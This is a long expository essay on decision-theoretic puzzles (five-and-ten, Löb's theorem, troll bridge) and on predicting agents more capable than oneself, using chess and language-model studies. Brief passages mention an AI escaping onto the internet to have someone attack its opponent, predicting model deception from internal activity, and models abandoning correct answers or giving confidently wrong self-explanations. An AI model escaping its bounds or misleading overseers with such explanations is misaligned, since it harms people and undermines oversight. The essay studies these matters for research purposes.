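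Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate model gives probability 0 to every action except the one the agent will take. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program always has this problem, because its action follows from the program. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with limited time can have it too, since it may still work out what it will do.

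To avoid the division, an agent can try to prove statements such as "if I take this action, I get $10" and pick the action with the best proven result, but this leads to a worse problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two programs, each of which can refer to the other's text. The world program *U* runs the agent *A* and returns whatever number *A* outputs. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

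$$(A = 5 \to U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \to U = y)$$

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If it finds none, it takes the $10. This looks safe, because nobody would expect a proof that the $5 is worth more. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

#### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If □*P* means "*P* has a proof", the theorem is

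$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P*", it can prove *P*. An essay in the journal *Inference* explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so the quoted statement is true for every *P*. Yet the system can prove it only when it can also prove *P* itself.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* has a proof, then *P*." Suppose the system has proved that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true.

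1. Assume that *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one.
2. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof of *P*. By the starting assumption, *P* is then true.
3. The system has now shown that if *L* has a proof, then *P*. But that is exactly what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, *P* follows.

#### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

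In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. A conditional whose first part is false is therefore always true. Let *P* be the statement "if *A* takes the $5, *U* returns 5, and if *A* takes the $10, *U* returns 0". The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that favours the $5.
3. The agent's program therefore makes it take the $5.
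4. *U* returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
5. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is true as well, because its first part is false.
6. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid, and *P* is true. The agent could also prove that taking the $10 yields 10. This would not create a contradiction, because the agent doesn't take the $10, so both conditionals about taking it have a false first part.

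Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a low evaluation of an action that an agent can prove only because the evaluation is "self-fulfilling" (*Spurious Counterfactuals*, 2022). The agent can't correct the evaluation by thinking more, because its proof contains no mistake, or by experience, because it never takes the $10 and sees what happens.

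Real agents have limited time, so they might miss a proof that exists, but they can't rely on this to avoid the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

### What the result depends on

The agent's program is biased, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change its default choice. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof about the results of its actions, shortest first, and takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, since it can quickly read the true payoffs from the world program.

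But that depends on the world being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers a world that does a long calculation before paying out the $10. A proof of the true payoff has to follow the calculation, so a spurious proof that ignores it can be shorter. An agent that tries short proofs first may then take the $5. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

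The argument also works only if the agent knows how it searches, because the second step infers that the agent finds a proof from the fact that one exists. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly when this knowledge is harmful. For each action separately, his agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first one it can prove, using an oracle that determines whether a statement has a proof.

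When the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the $5 if the first payoff it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. For example, it takes the $5 if it starts by testing 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5. It takes the $10 if it starts by testing 0 for both and settles ties in favour of the $10. Changing only the order in which the agent tests payoffs can therefore change whether it chooses well. The wiki entry *5-and-10* (2026) likewise concludes that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself.

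### Adding a little uncertainty

No agent can be certain that its hardware works, so perhaps it should never give an action a probability of exactly 0. The division is then defined, but its result can be absurd.

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do other harmful things. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and a damaged agent goes on to lose 100. The agent expects 10 − 100 = −90 if it goes right, so it goes left. The chance of damage doesn't affect this estimate, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion, because the agent is assuming that it has gone right. An undamaged agent would get 10 by going right, but the estimate excludes this outcome because the agent believes it would go right only if damaged.

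Soares and Fallenstein conclude that conditioning on an action has another problem besides undefined probabilities. It also takes into account whatever might cause the agent to take the action, and these causes may have nothing to do with the action's effects. In their version, the agent would pay a large sum to be reset if it learned that it was about to take the best action.

An agent that is uncertain about its own action may also still be able to prove what other parts of the world will do. In a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader suggested that the agent should always leave an infinitesimal chance of acting otherwise. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent and a twin running the same program each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards any proof about its own choice, but it can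 still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the $5, so that taking the $10 would yield nothing. It can also prove that the twins always choose the same amount, so that taking the $10 would yield $10. If the program takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, as the proof about the twin concluded.

A logical inductor, the market that prices mathematical sentences, can have the same problem without any spurious proof. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders have too little money to move the price, so the agent believes this and takes the $5. The market then cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it the next day. This is a worst case and shows only that some logical inductors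 fail, but that is enough to show that their guarantee doesn't cover beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

### Forcing the agent to explore

The trader would lose money if the agent sometimes took the $10. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every action with some small probability ε. This works in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent comes to take the $10 except when it is exploring.

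The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploration can be disastrous because the agent will eventually try irreversible actions. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores and instead learns by simulating worlds in which its random draws turned out differently. This avoids most of the danger, but it assumes that nothing else in the world responds to what the agent does in the simulations.

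Even harmless exploration can mislead an agent about the value of an action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's program. An agent with a policy of stealing would not get the job, but a random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not consider a single anomaly worth punishing. So an agent that learns about theft only from its random thefts will overestimate the value of stealing.

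*Two Major Obstacles* makes the same point with a predictor that knows as much as the agent. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the predictor's probability that it will take the $5. The agent usually takes the $5 but explores at random on 1% of days. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of 99%, and the agent usually earns 5 + 99 = $104. When it explores, it takes the $10 and earns 10 + 99 = $109, so it learns that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor's probability then falls to 1% and the agent earns only 10 + 1 = $11, but its exploration keeps confirming that taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5.

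### Taking any action one can prove one won't take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls it playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise it finds a proven payoff for each action and picks the action with the highest payoff. The agent needs an oracle for this check, since no program can tell in general whether a proof exists.

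Suppose the agent could prove that taking the $10 yields 0. It can also prove from the world program that taking it yields 10. It could then prove that it won't take the $10, so the rule would make it take the $10 at once. The agent would have proved something false. If its logic is sound, this cannot happen, so the spurious proof does not exist.

An agent can get the same protection by testing the highest possible payoff first for every action. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, which would lead to the same kind of contradiction. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for the kind of agent he studied, this is the only search order that guarantees the best action in every such world.

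He still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The method also requires a proof of each action's outcome, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that such proofs may not exist in a world with randomness or with other agents that search for proofs.

#### The troll bridge

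The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the chicken rule itself causes the mistake. An agent can stay where it is and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. It gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. If it gives probability 0 to crossing, the chicken rule makes it cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

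1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose it crosses.
2. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it is not crossing for the higher expected utility.
3. It must therefore be crossing because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.

A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. As long as its logic is consistent, the chicken rule never applies, and an agent that crossed because that had the higher expected utility would get 10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, so its refusal isn't caution about a small risk.

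Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each crossing, then discover the proof and never choose to cross again.

A reader of the post defended an agent that acts only on proofs, arguing that it has reason not to cross. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, which would mean it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. The author agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously mad, but compared it with choosing a chess move. A player considering an unusual move should work out what it does to the game. If she assumes that she would have to be insane to make it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move only because she doesn't usually make it. This seems right to me as a criticism of the agent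 that weighs probabilities, but it doesn't include a rule for which inferences to leave out.

### Whether counterfactuals need a foundation

Most people would solve the five-and-ten problem by imagining the agent with each bill and ignoring why the agent took it. Causal decision theory formalizes this. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links into the agent's action, sets the action to each option in turn, and works out the effects. It then assigns a value of 5 to taking the $5 and 10 to taking the $10.

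But someone first has to find the action in the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate model of a machine contains transistors and no single item called "the action". Cutting the links also separates the agent from its copies. In Garrabrant's case of the matching twins, a causal agent that expects its twin to take the $5 takes the $5 too, and so does the twin. Researchers turned to proofs because an agent can use them to find its copies anywhere in the world program.

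Demski and Garrabrant admit that the right answer is easy to see from outside. A theorist who says that the agent should have taken the $10 is imagining a different program in its place and has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. This suggests that the agent or the theorist invents counterfactuals, and that there are no further facts about them to discover. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the mystery remains, because "there is *something* intelligent agents do, in the real world, to make decisions". The agent that takes the $5 has also invented a counterfactual, and a theory of good choice has to explain what is wrong with that counterfactual.

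In the 2018 discussion, a more sceptical commenter called Shmi argued that an agent that examines its program and sees that it takes the $10 can stop there, since anything that took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov answered that an agent may use the result to decide, and can respond to a prediction of $5 by taking the $10. Shmi thought that a wrong prediction only showed the need for a better way to analyse programs. But the agent in the five-and-ten problem predicts itself perfectly, so if it stopped there, it would keep taking the $5. Shmi's view describes an agent whose program is already good, but doesn't explain how to write such a program.

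Humans rarely have this trouble, although their counterfactuals can be just as strange. Demski remarks that someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd belief does no harm because it is about the worse option.

### Proposals for better counterfactuals

The standard philosophical account evaluates "if *A* had happened, *B* would have" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which *A* happens. If an agent's action follows logically from its program, there is no possible world in which that program does anything else. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is part of a continuing effort to give them a logic. To be useful to an agent, such a logic would have to determine what would happen to all the other programs if one program broke the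 laws of logic and gave a different output, a question that Soares and Fallenstein raise.

*A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals* proposes that an agent should not infer an action's utility from the fact that it decided on the action. This would rule out both the cosmic ray and the troll, but it is hard to turn into a formal test. One candidate test rejects an if-then statement when the shortest way to prove it is to refute the "if" part. Slepnev answered that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Eisenstat's bridge problem was originally a counterexample to a proposal based on proof length.

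Another approach is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that avoid this. Such a logic might block the proof that leads the agent to take the $5. It would not be enough for the agent to work out what the $10 is worth, because an agent that learned of its choice in some other way could still prove anything about the action it won't take.

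Meulemans and colleagues (2025) return to evidential reasoning, arguing that an agent's choice carries real information about similar agents, which a causal agent ignores. That is a good reason not to cut every link between an action and its causes, but some of those links mislead the agent in the cosmic ray example. Their theory also allows spurious counterfactuals. The two shops that gave their goods away forever had correct beliefs about everything that happened, but held a spurious counterfactual about the one thing they never tried.

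## Forecasting an agent more capable than oneself

The agent with the $5 and $10 bills could work out its own choice because it knew its own program and had time to analyse it. Someone playing against a much stronger chess player usually can't work out her opponent's next move, but she may have a very good idea of how the game will end.

### An unwritable story and a drive to the airport

The writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have greatly increased, and he thought the important story would be a sequel about the first human enhanced the same way. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but he has to think of the character's ideas himself. Vinge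 concluded that extrapolating history also fails once there are intelligences greater than ours.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the result of a more capable agent's actions can still be predictable. Suppose a weak chess player believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than another grandmaster, Mr. G. To guess either man's next move, she can only look for the best move she can find, so she guesses the same move for both. Her belief that Kasparov is better affects only her forecast of the result.

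Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of his turns, but you expect to arrive. If he lived in another part of the city, he would make different turns and you would still expect to arrive.

### The argument from copying

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, states the general claim. In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The argument has four steps:

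1. Suppose a weaker player can predict the stronger player's move in every position, in the time she has for her own move.
2. Whenever she has to move, she can ask what the stronger player would do in her place and do that.
3. She then plays exactly as the stronger player would, and gets the same results.
4. She is therefore not weaker, which contradicts the assumption.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that it is impossible to accurately predict the decisions of a machine smarter than humans, even if we know what it ultimately wants. According to the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as it is.

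The conclusion rules out a perfect record, but a weaker player might still predict nearly every move. If she is right 95% of the time, she has a 13% chance of predicting 40 moves without a mistake, and one mistake can lose a game. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

The second step also assumes that the predictor would act on her prediction. A commenter on the post *more on predicting agents* imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other would do, and each thinks their own way is better. If Bob's way is better, Alice can predict him perfectly and still do worse. The argument therefore shows only that a perfect predictor has the means to do as well as the agent she predicts. To use them, she must also recognize that the other agent is better.

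### Uncertain moves and a near-certain result

Entropy measures a forecaster's uncertainty as the log loss she expects on average. If 20 moves seem equally likely, her uncertainty about the next one is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If she thinks the stronger player has a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing, her uncertainty about the result is

$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

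If she is equally unsure of each of the stronger player's next 40 moves, her uncertainty about them totals 173 bits, while her uncertainty about the winner is still only 0.08 bits. Being less sure of a capable agent's actions but more sure of their outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

Chess players have a standard way to turn a difference in skill into a forecast. According to Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, Arpad Elo developed his rating system in the 1950s, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1971. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, the system gives an expected score of

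$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts 1/2. If we ignore draws, this is also the probability of winning.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Uncertainty about the winner, without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Ratings come from past results, so someone who barely knows the rules can use them.

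The table also shows that confidence about the result depends on the gap in strength between the two sides, not on the strength of either one. Writers often use Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a stronger agent. But it won by only 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 58 points. A spectator who expected that gap would have been unsure of the moves and almost as unsure of who would win each game. Deep Blue is a good example of Vingean uncertainty only against an ordinary player.

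### RandomBlue

Uncertainty about a strong player's moves differs from uncertainty about random moves. Suppose a forecaster watches Deep Blue play and gives a probability to each of its possible moves in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so if the forecaster gives a queen sacrifice 3%, RandomBlue sacrifices its queen 3% of the time.

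Her forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to beat an ordinary opponent easily and RandomBlue to lose. RandomBlue is even weaker than she is, because she would always play the move she thought best, while RandomBlue plays it only some of the time. If she gives blunders a total probability of 2% on each move, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. She can't prevent this by giving blunders a probability of zero, because some moves that look like blunders to her are brilliant.

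A surprising move also shifts her expectations in opposite directions, depending on the player. Suppose she gives her favourite move a 60% chance of winning, and the player chooses one she gives only 30%. If the player is Deep Blue, the move is probably better than her favourite for some reason she has missed, so she becomes more confident that Deep Blue will win. If the player is RandomBlue, she has no reason to change her opinion of the move, so she becomes more confident that RandomBlue will lose.

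#### The chain rule

A logically omniscient forecaster could not expect different results from the two players. Suppose the same person plays against both without knowing which is which, so his replies follow the same probabilities. The chain rule gives the probability of a whole game, where *m*ᵢ is the *i*th move by either side:

$$P(m_1, \ldots, m_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(m_i \mid m_1, \ldots, m_{i-1})$$

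RandomBlue makes each move with the probability she assigns to Deep Blue making it, and the opponent's replies have the same probabilities in both cases. Every complete game is therefore as likely against RandomBlue as against Deep Blue. Her probability of a win is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that end in a win, so it is also the same for both players.

If she gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning and RandomBlue a 5% chance, at least one of these numbers does not follow from her forecasts of the moves. She hasn't noticed because she hasn't done the sum over possible games, which has about 10¹⁰⁴ terms if there are 20 options per move and 40 moves for each side. Her confidence in Deep Blue comes from its record. The difference in her expectations is therefore a case of logical uncertainty.

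The drive to the airport differs from chess because even a logically omniscient passenger could be unsure of each turn but confident of the destination. Suppose there are ten junctions with two exits each, and only one route leads to the airport. You give each exit a probability of 1/2, but you think your friend has a 99% chance of getting there. A driver who tossed a coin at every junction would have a chance of 1 in 1,024. These beliefs are consistent because the result depends on the map as well as the turns, and you expect your friend's turns to fit the map even though you don't know it yourself. In chess, the rules already imply which moves are good, so a forecaster who knows the rules can fail to know the good moves only because she hasn't worked them out.

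### Objections to the principle

A reader of Arbital's entry objected that we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out its program with pen and paper. Regan reports a 1990 forecast about a machine that would examine a billion positions per second. A person who examined one position per second would need about 5,700 years to reproduce three minutes of that machine's work. She would then know the machine's move, but she would also have found an equally good move herself. So the objection doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that we have to compare the predictor and the agent under stated limits on time and equipment.

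The same reader suggested that machines such as Deep Blue are merely faster than us, not more intelligent. If a player faces a copy of herself that thinks 1,000 times as fast, the copy does 50 hours of thinking in three minutes. She could predict its move if she had 50 hours, but she can't do it in three minutes. Calling the copy faster rather than more intelligent doesn't make its move any easier to predict.

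The phrase about perfect play excludes solved games, which are a real exception. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can force a draw, so no opponent can be better at it. The opponent's moves may still be unpredictable, since all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play, but this doesn't come from superior skill. Real games, however, take place in a world that nobody has solved, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a machine might have options outside the game. It might, for example, find a way onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

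A more serious objection is that a statistical model might predict moves it could never have devised. After studying a million of a grandmaster's games, a program could learn which moves he tends to make without learning why they are good. But if it predicted every one of his moves, we could have it play them, and it would then be as strong as he is, so it would not be a counterexample. An imperfect model may predict most of his moves and still play much worse than he does, because the moves it misses can be the ones that decide the game. The principle allows this, so it is not by itself a reason to expect that a stronger agent will be hard to predict most of the time.

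The converse of the principle is false, because an agent can be hard to predict without being capable. *more on predicting agents* suggests that we could judge which of two agents is more intelligent by whether one can predict the other. In its example, an agent acts according to a polynomial, and a predictor that can represent only simpler polynomials will usually mispredict it. A commenter replied that by this standard nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator. Arbital notes that an AI might surprise us because it searches among options that humans handle badly, even if it is less competent overall.

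### A predictor with limited time

We can restate the principle to include these limits. Suppose an agent does better at some task than any program that takes at most *t* steps. Then no such program can predict all the agent's actions, because a program that could predict them could also take them and do equally well. This version allows for the person who uses pen and paper and for the fast copy, since both take more than *t* steps to make their predictions. It also excludes tic-tac-toe, which a short program can play perfectly.

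The restatement has content because extra time can help, as shown by the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. If one time limit is sufficiently larger than another, some yes-or-no problem can be solved by a program within the larger limit but not by any program within the smaller one. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the length of the question. For a question of 1,000 symbols, that is a billion steps compared with a million.

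*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the diagonal argument behind this theorem to decisions that must be made within *T* steps. If some program could always predict these decisions within *T* steps, another program could use it to predict its own decision, do the opposite, like the machine with two lamps, and still finish in time. So any general method of predicting such decisions must sometimes take more than *T* steps. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), which discusses the argument, notes that a program given enough time can still predict every such decision.

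The hierarchy theorem is also relevant to the dispute about Scriven's diner. Lewis and Richardson denied that one diner could defeat every predictor. Suppose the diner takes *n*³ steps to solve a yes-or-no problem that no program can solve in *n*², and orders fish if the answer is yes and soup if it is no. She defeats every predictor limited to *n*² steps. Each of them must be wrong about infinitely many questions, because otherwise it could store a list of its mistakes and correct them. Lewis and Richardson are still right, because a predictor with *n*³ steps can do the same calculation and predict every order.

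These theorems are about the worst case. Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions needs, on average, at least as much computation as we do, but his proof establishes this only for some decisions. A program that counts to a billion and then always answers yes takes a long time to run but is easy to predict. The theorems also don't establish how often a predictor with less time would be wrong about a chess program or a person, so that has to be measured.

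### What a forecast of the outcome needs

To expect your friend to reach the airport, you need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, that he can plan a route and that he knows the city. That is, you need to know his goal and how competent he is at reaching it in these surroundings. If he were secretly taking you to a surprise party, you would be just as confident that he was driving to the airport, but you would be wrong. You might not find out until late in the drive, because you couldn't tell from his early turns where he was going.

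You can also know an agent's main goal and still be wrong about what the goal leaves open. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compares grandmasters with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A person with an advantage often simplifies the position to win quickly and safely. AlphaZero's training didn't reward faster wins, so it sometimes chooses a slow one. A spectator who knew only that it played to win could predict its victory but might badly misjudge how long the game would last.

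Even if we don't know an agent's goal, we may still recognize some of its means. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. She could then predict that the machine would keep distributing power, but not what the result would be.

Someone who knows less than an agent may be unable to judge its competence from its plans. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but he wouldn't know the physics needed to see why the air conditioner would work. He could learn to trust its designer only from the designer's record on other problems.

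A record of past results is therefore a better basis for a forecast, and a simple predictor can use one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, trained to predict whether a language model would succeed at a task, without running the model. Its inputs are the task's scores on 18 kinds of demand and on how easy the answer is to guess. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that smaller language models can predict larger ones' performance on certain tasks. These predictors don't need to be able to do the tasks themselves to forecast how well an agent will do.

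Asking the agent to predict its own success is less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model tested overestimated its success rate.

### How often chess players match stronger ones

The best measurements come from chess, where psychologists have long linked prediction with skill. *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which measures playing strength partly through a move-prediction task.

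*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves that different chess programs chose in the same positions from online human games. One was Stockfish, a leading program whose strength depends on its search depth, roughly how many moves ahead it searches. The others included Leela, an open version of AlphaZero, at several stages of its training, and Maia, a set of networks trained to predict the moves of human players at various levels.

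| Program | How often it chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 |
|---|---|
| Stockfish at depth 1 | 45% |
| Stockfish at depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 9 | 63% |
| Stockfish at depth 11 | 69% |
| Five versions of Leela, weakest to strongest | 23%, 28%, 35%, 40%, 47% |
| Five versions of Maia | 42% to 46% |

The Stockfish rows resemble the case of a player facing a faster copy of herself. The less the program searches, the less often it finds the deeper version's move, and even at depth 11 it misses three moves in ten. But agreement doesn't depend on strength alone, because two strong programs can prefer different good moves. The strongest Leela agreed with the deep Stockfish no more often than Stockfish at depth 5 did. The programs were also choosing their own moves, not trying to predict Stockfish's, so a program trained to predict Stockfish might do better.

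A stronger player isn't necessarily good at predicting weaker ones. At depth 15, Stockfish matched human moves at most 41% of the time, while each version of Maia matched 51% to 53% at the skill level it predicted best. Predicting a weaker player exactly requires predicting their mistakes, which Maia learned from 12 million games at each level. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats Maia as the state of the art and reports a 25% improvement.

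Maia's results also suggest that players don't always become harder to predict as they improve. Its peak accuracy rose slightly with the players' level, from 50.8% to 52.9%. Both Maia and Leela did better when the human played a good move, and when one move was clearly better than the rest. A strong player is more likely to find the obvious move, and so is easier to predict in simple positions.

Grandmasters have tried to find AlphaZero's choices in much harder positions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, then selected ideas that seemed absent from human play. Four grandmasters first chose AlphaZero's move in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the resulting puzzles. After studying its analysis of those puzzles, they chose its move in 42%, 42%, 58% and 44% of new ones.

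The first set of figures shows that some of AlphaZero's moves are hard to find even for the world's best players. It gives little evidence about AlphaZero's ordinary moves, because the puzzles were chosen to be difficult and new. The improvement suggests that people can learn part of how a stronger player thinks, but only four players took part, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, much as Alice can predict Bob's plan and still prefer her own.

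### Predicting language models

Engineers can speed up a slow AI agent by using a fast, cheap model to predict its next action. The system starts the following step early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja et al., 2025) tested this with two versions of GPT-5 playing chess. One reasoned at length about its move, while the other reasoned briefly and offered three predictions of that move. On average, one of the three was right 54.7% of the time.

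In a simulated online shop, Ye and colleagues' predictors correctly guessed between 22% and 38% of the agent's requests for data, and stronger predictors did better. The predictors also had to guess what the customer would say next, so some of their errors came from mispredicting the customer rather than the agent.

An agent may be the best available predictor of its own next action. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) asked models to guess an agent's next use of a tool, such as a search engine, including every detail of the request. The best smaller model from the same family was right 18.6% of the time. The agent was right 29.1% of the time when it had to guess without its usual reasoning, and training raised this to 61.2%. We would expect the smaller model's poor result from Vinge's principle, but the agent's own errors show how much accurate prediction depends on the time available to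 think.

*DualSpec* (2026) tested model size and thinking time separately. A small model that reasoned first came closer to matching a large reasoning agent's search queries than a large model that answered immediately did. The large model did better at matching the agent's choice of which web page to open. Neither model matched the agent exactly, but the agent's final answers stayed about as accurate when the models' actions replaced some of its own.

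#### Similarity and broad tendencies

A predictor's similarity to the agent can matter more than its general capability. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained the language model Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from records of it. Llama predicted itself better, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The paper took this as evidence that models can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting similar models and each is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the experiments it examined, a simple linear formula applied to the words of the question predicted the model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The formula could not do the model's tasks, so a statistical predictor can be far weaker than the agent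 it predicts.

Broad tendencies are easier to predict than exact actions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often 12 models did things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, and how this varied between situations. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, predicted each model's behaviour from records of its past behaviour and reached about 0.3. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction gave 0.53. Some of the 12 models were newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, but these correlations are averages that also include small models, so they don't show how well it predicted the stronger ones.

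Small predictors can also use a model's internal activity. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trained such predictors to forecast that activity before the model began its answer, and the forecasts still carried information about whether the answer would involve behaviour such as deception. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't give the answer's wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes a similar distinction. If a model explains that its news summaries include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the exact words.

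There is still little evidence on whether people or weaker models can predict stronger ones. Most of this research was designed to save time or to test explanations, and it rarely varies the gap in ability while holding everything else constant. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, tested people as well as models, but to find out whether explanations help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer, with five predictors ranging from a small model to a leading one. The agents' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the predictors. Explanations from agents trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident and often wrong.

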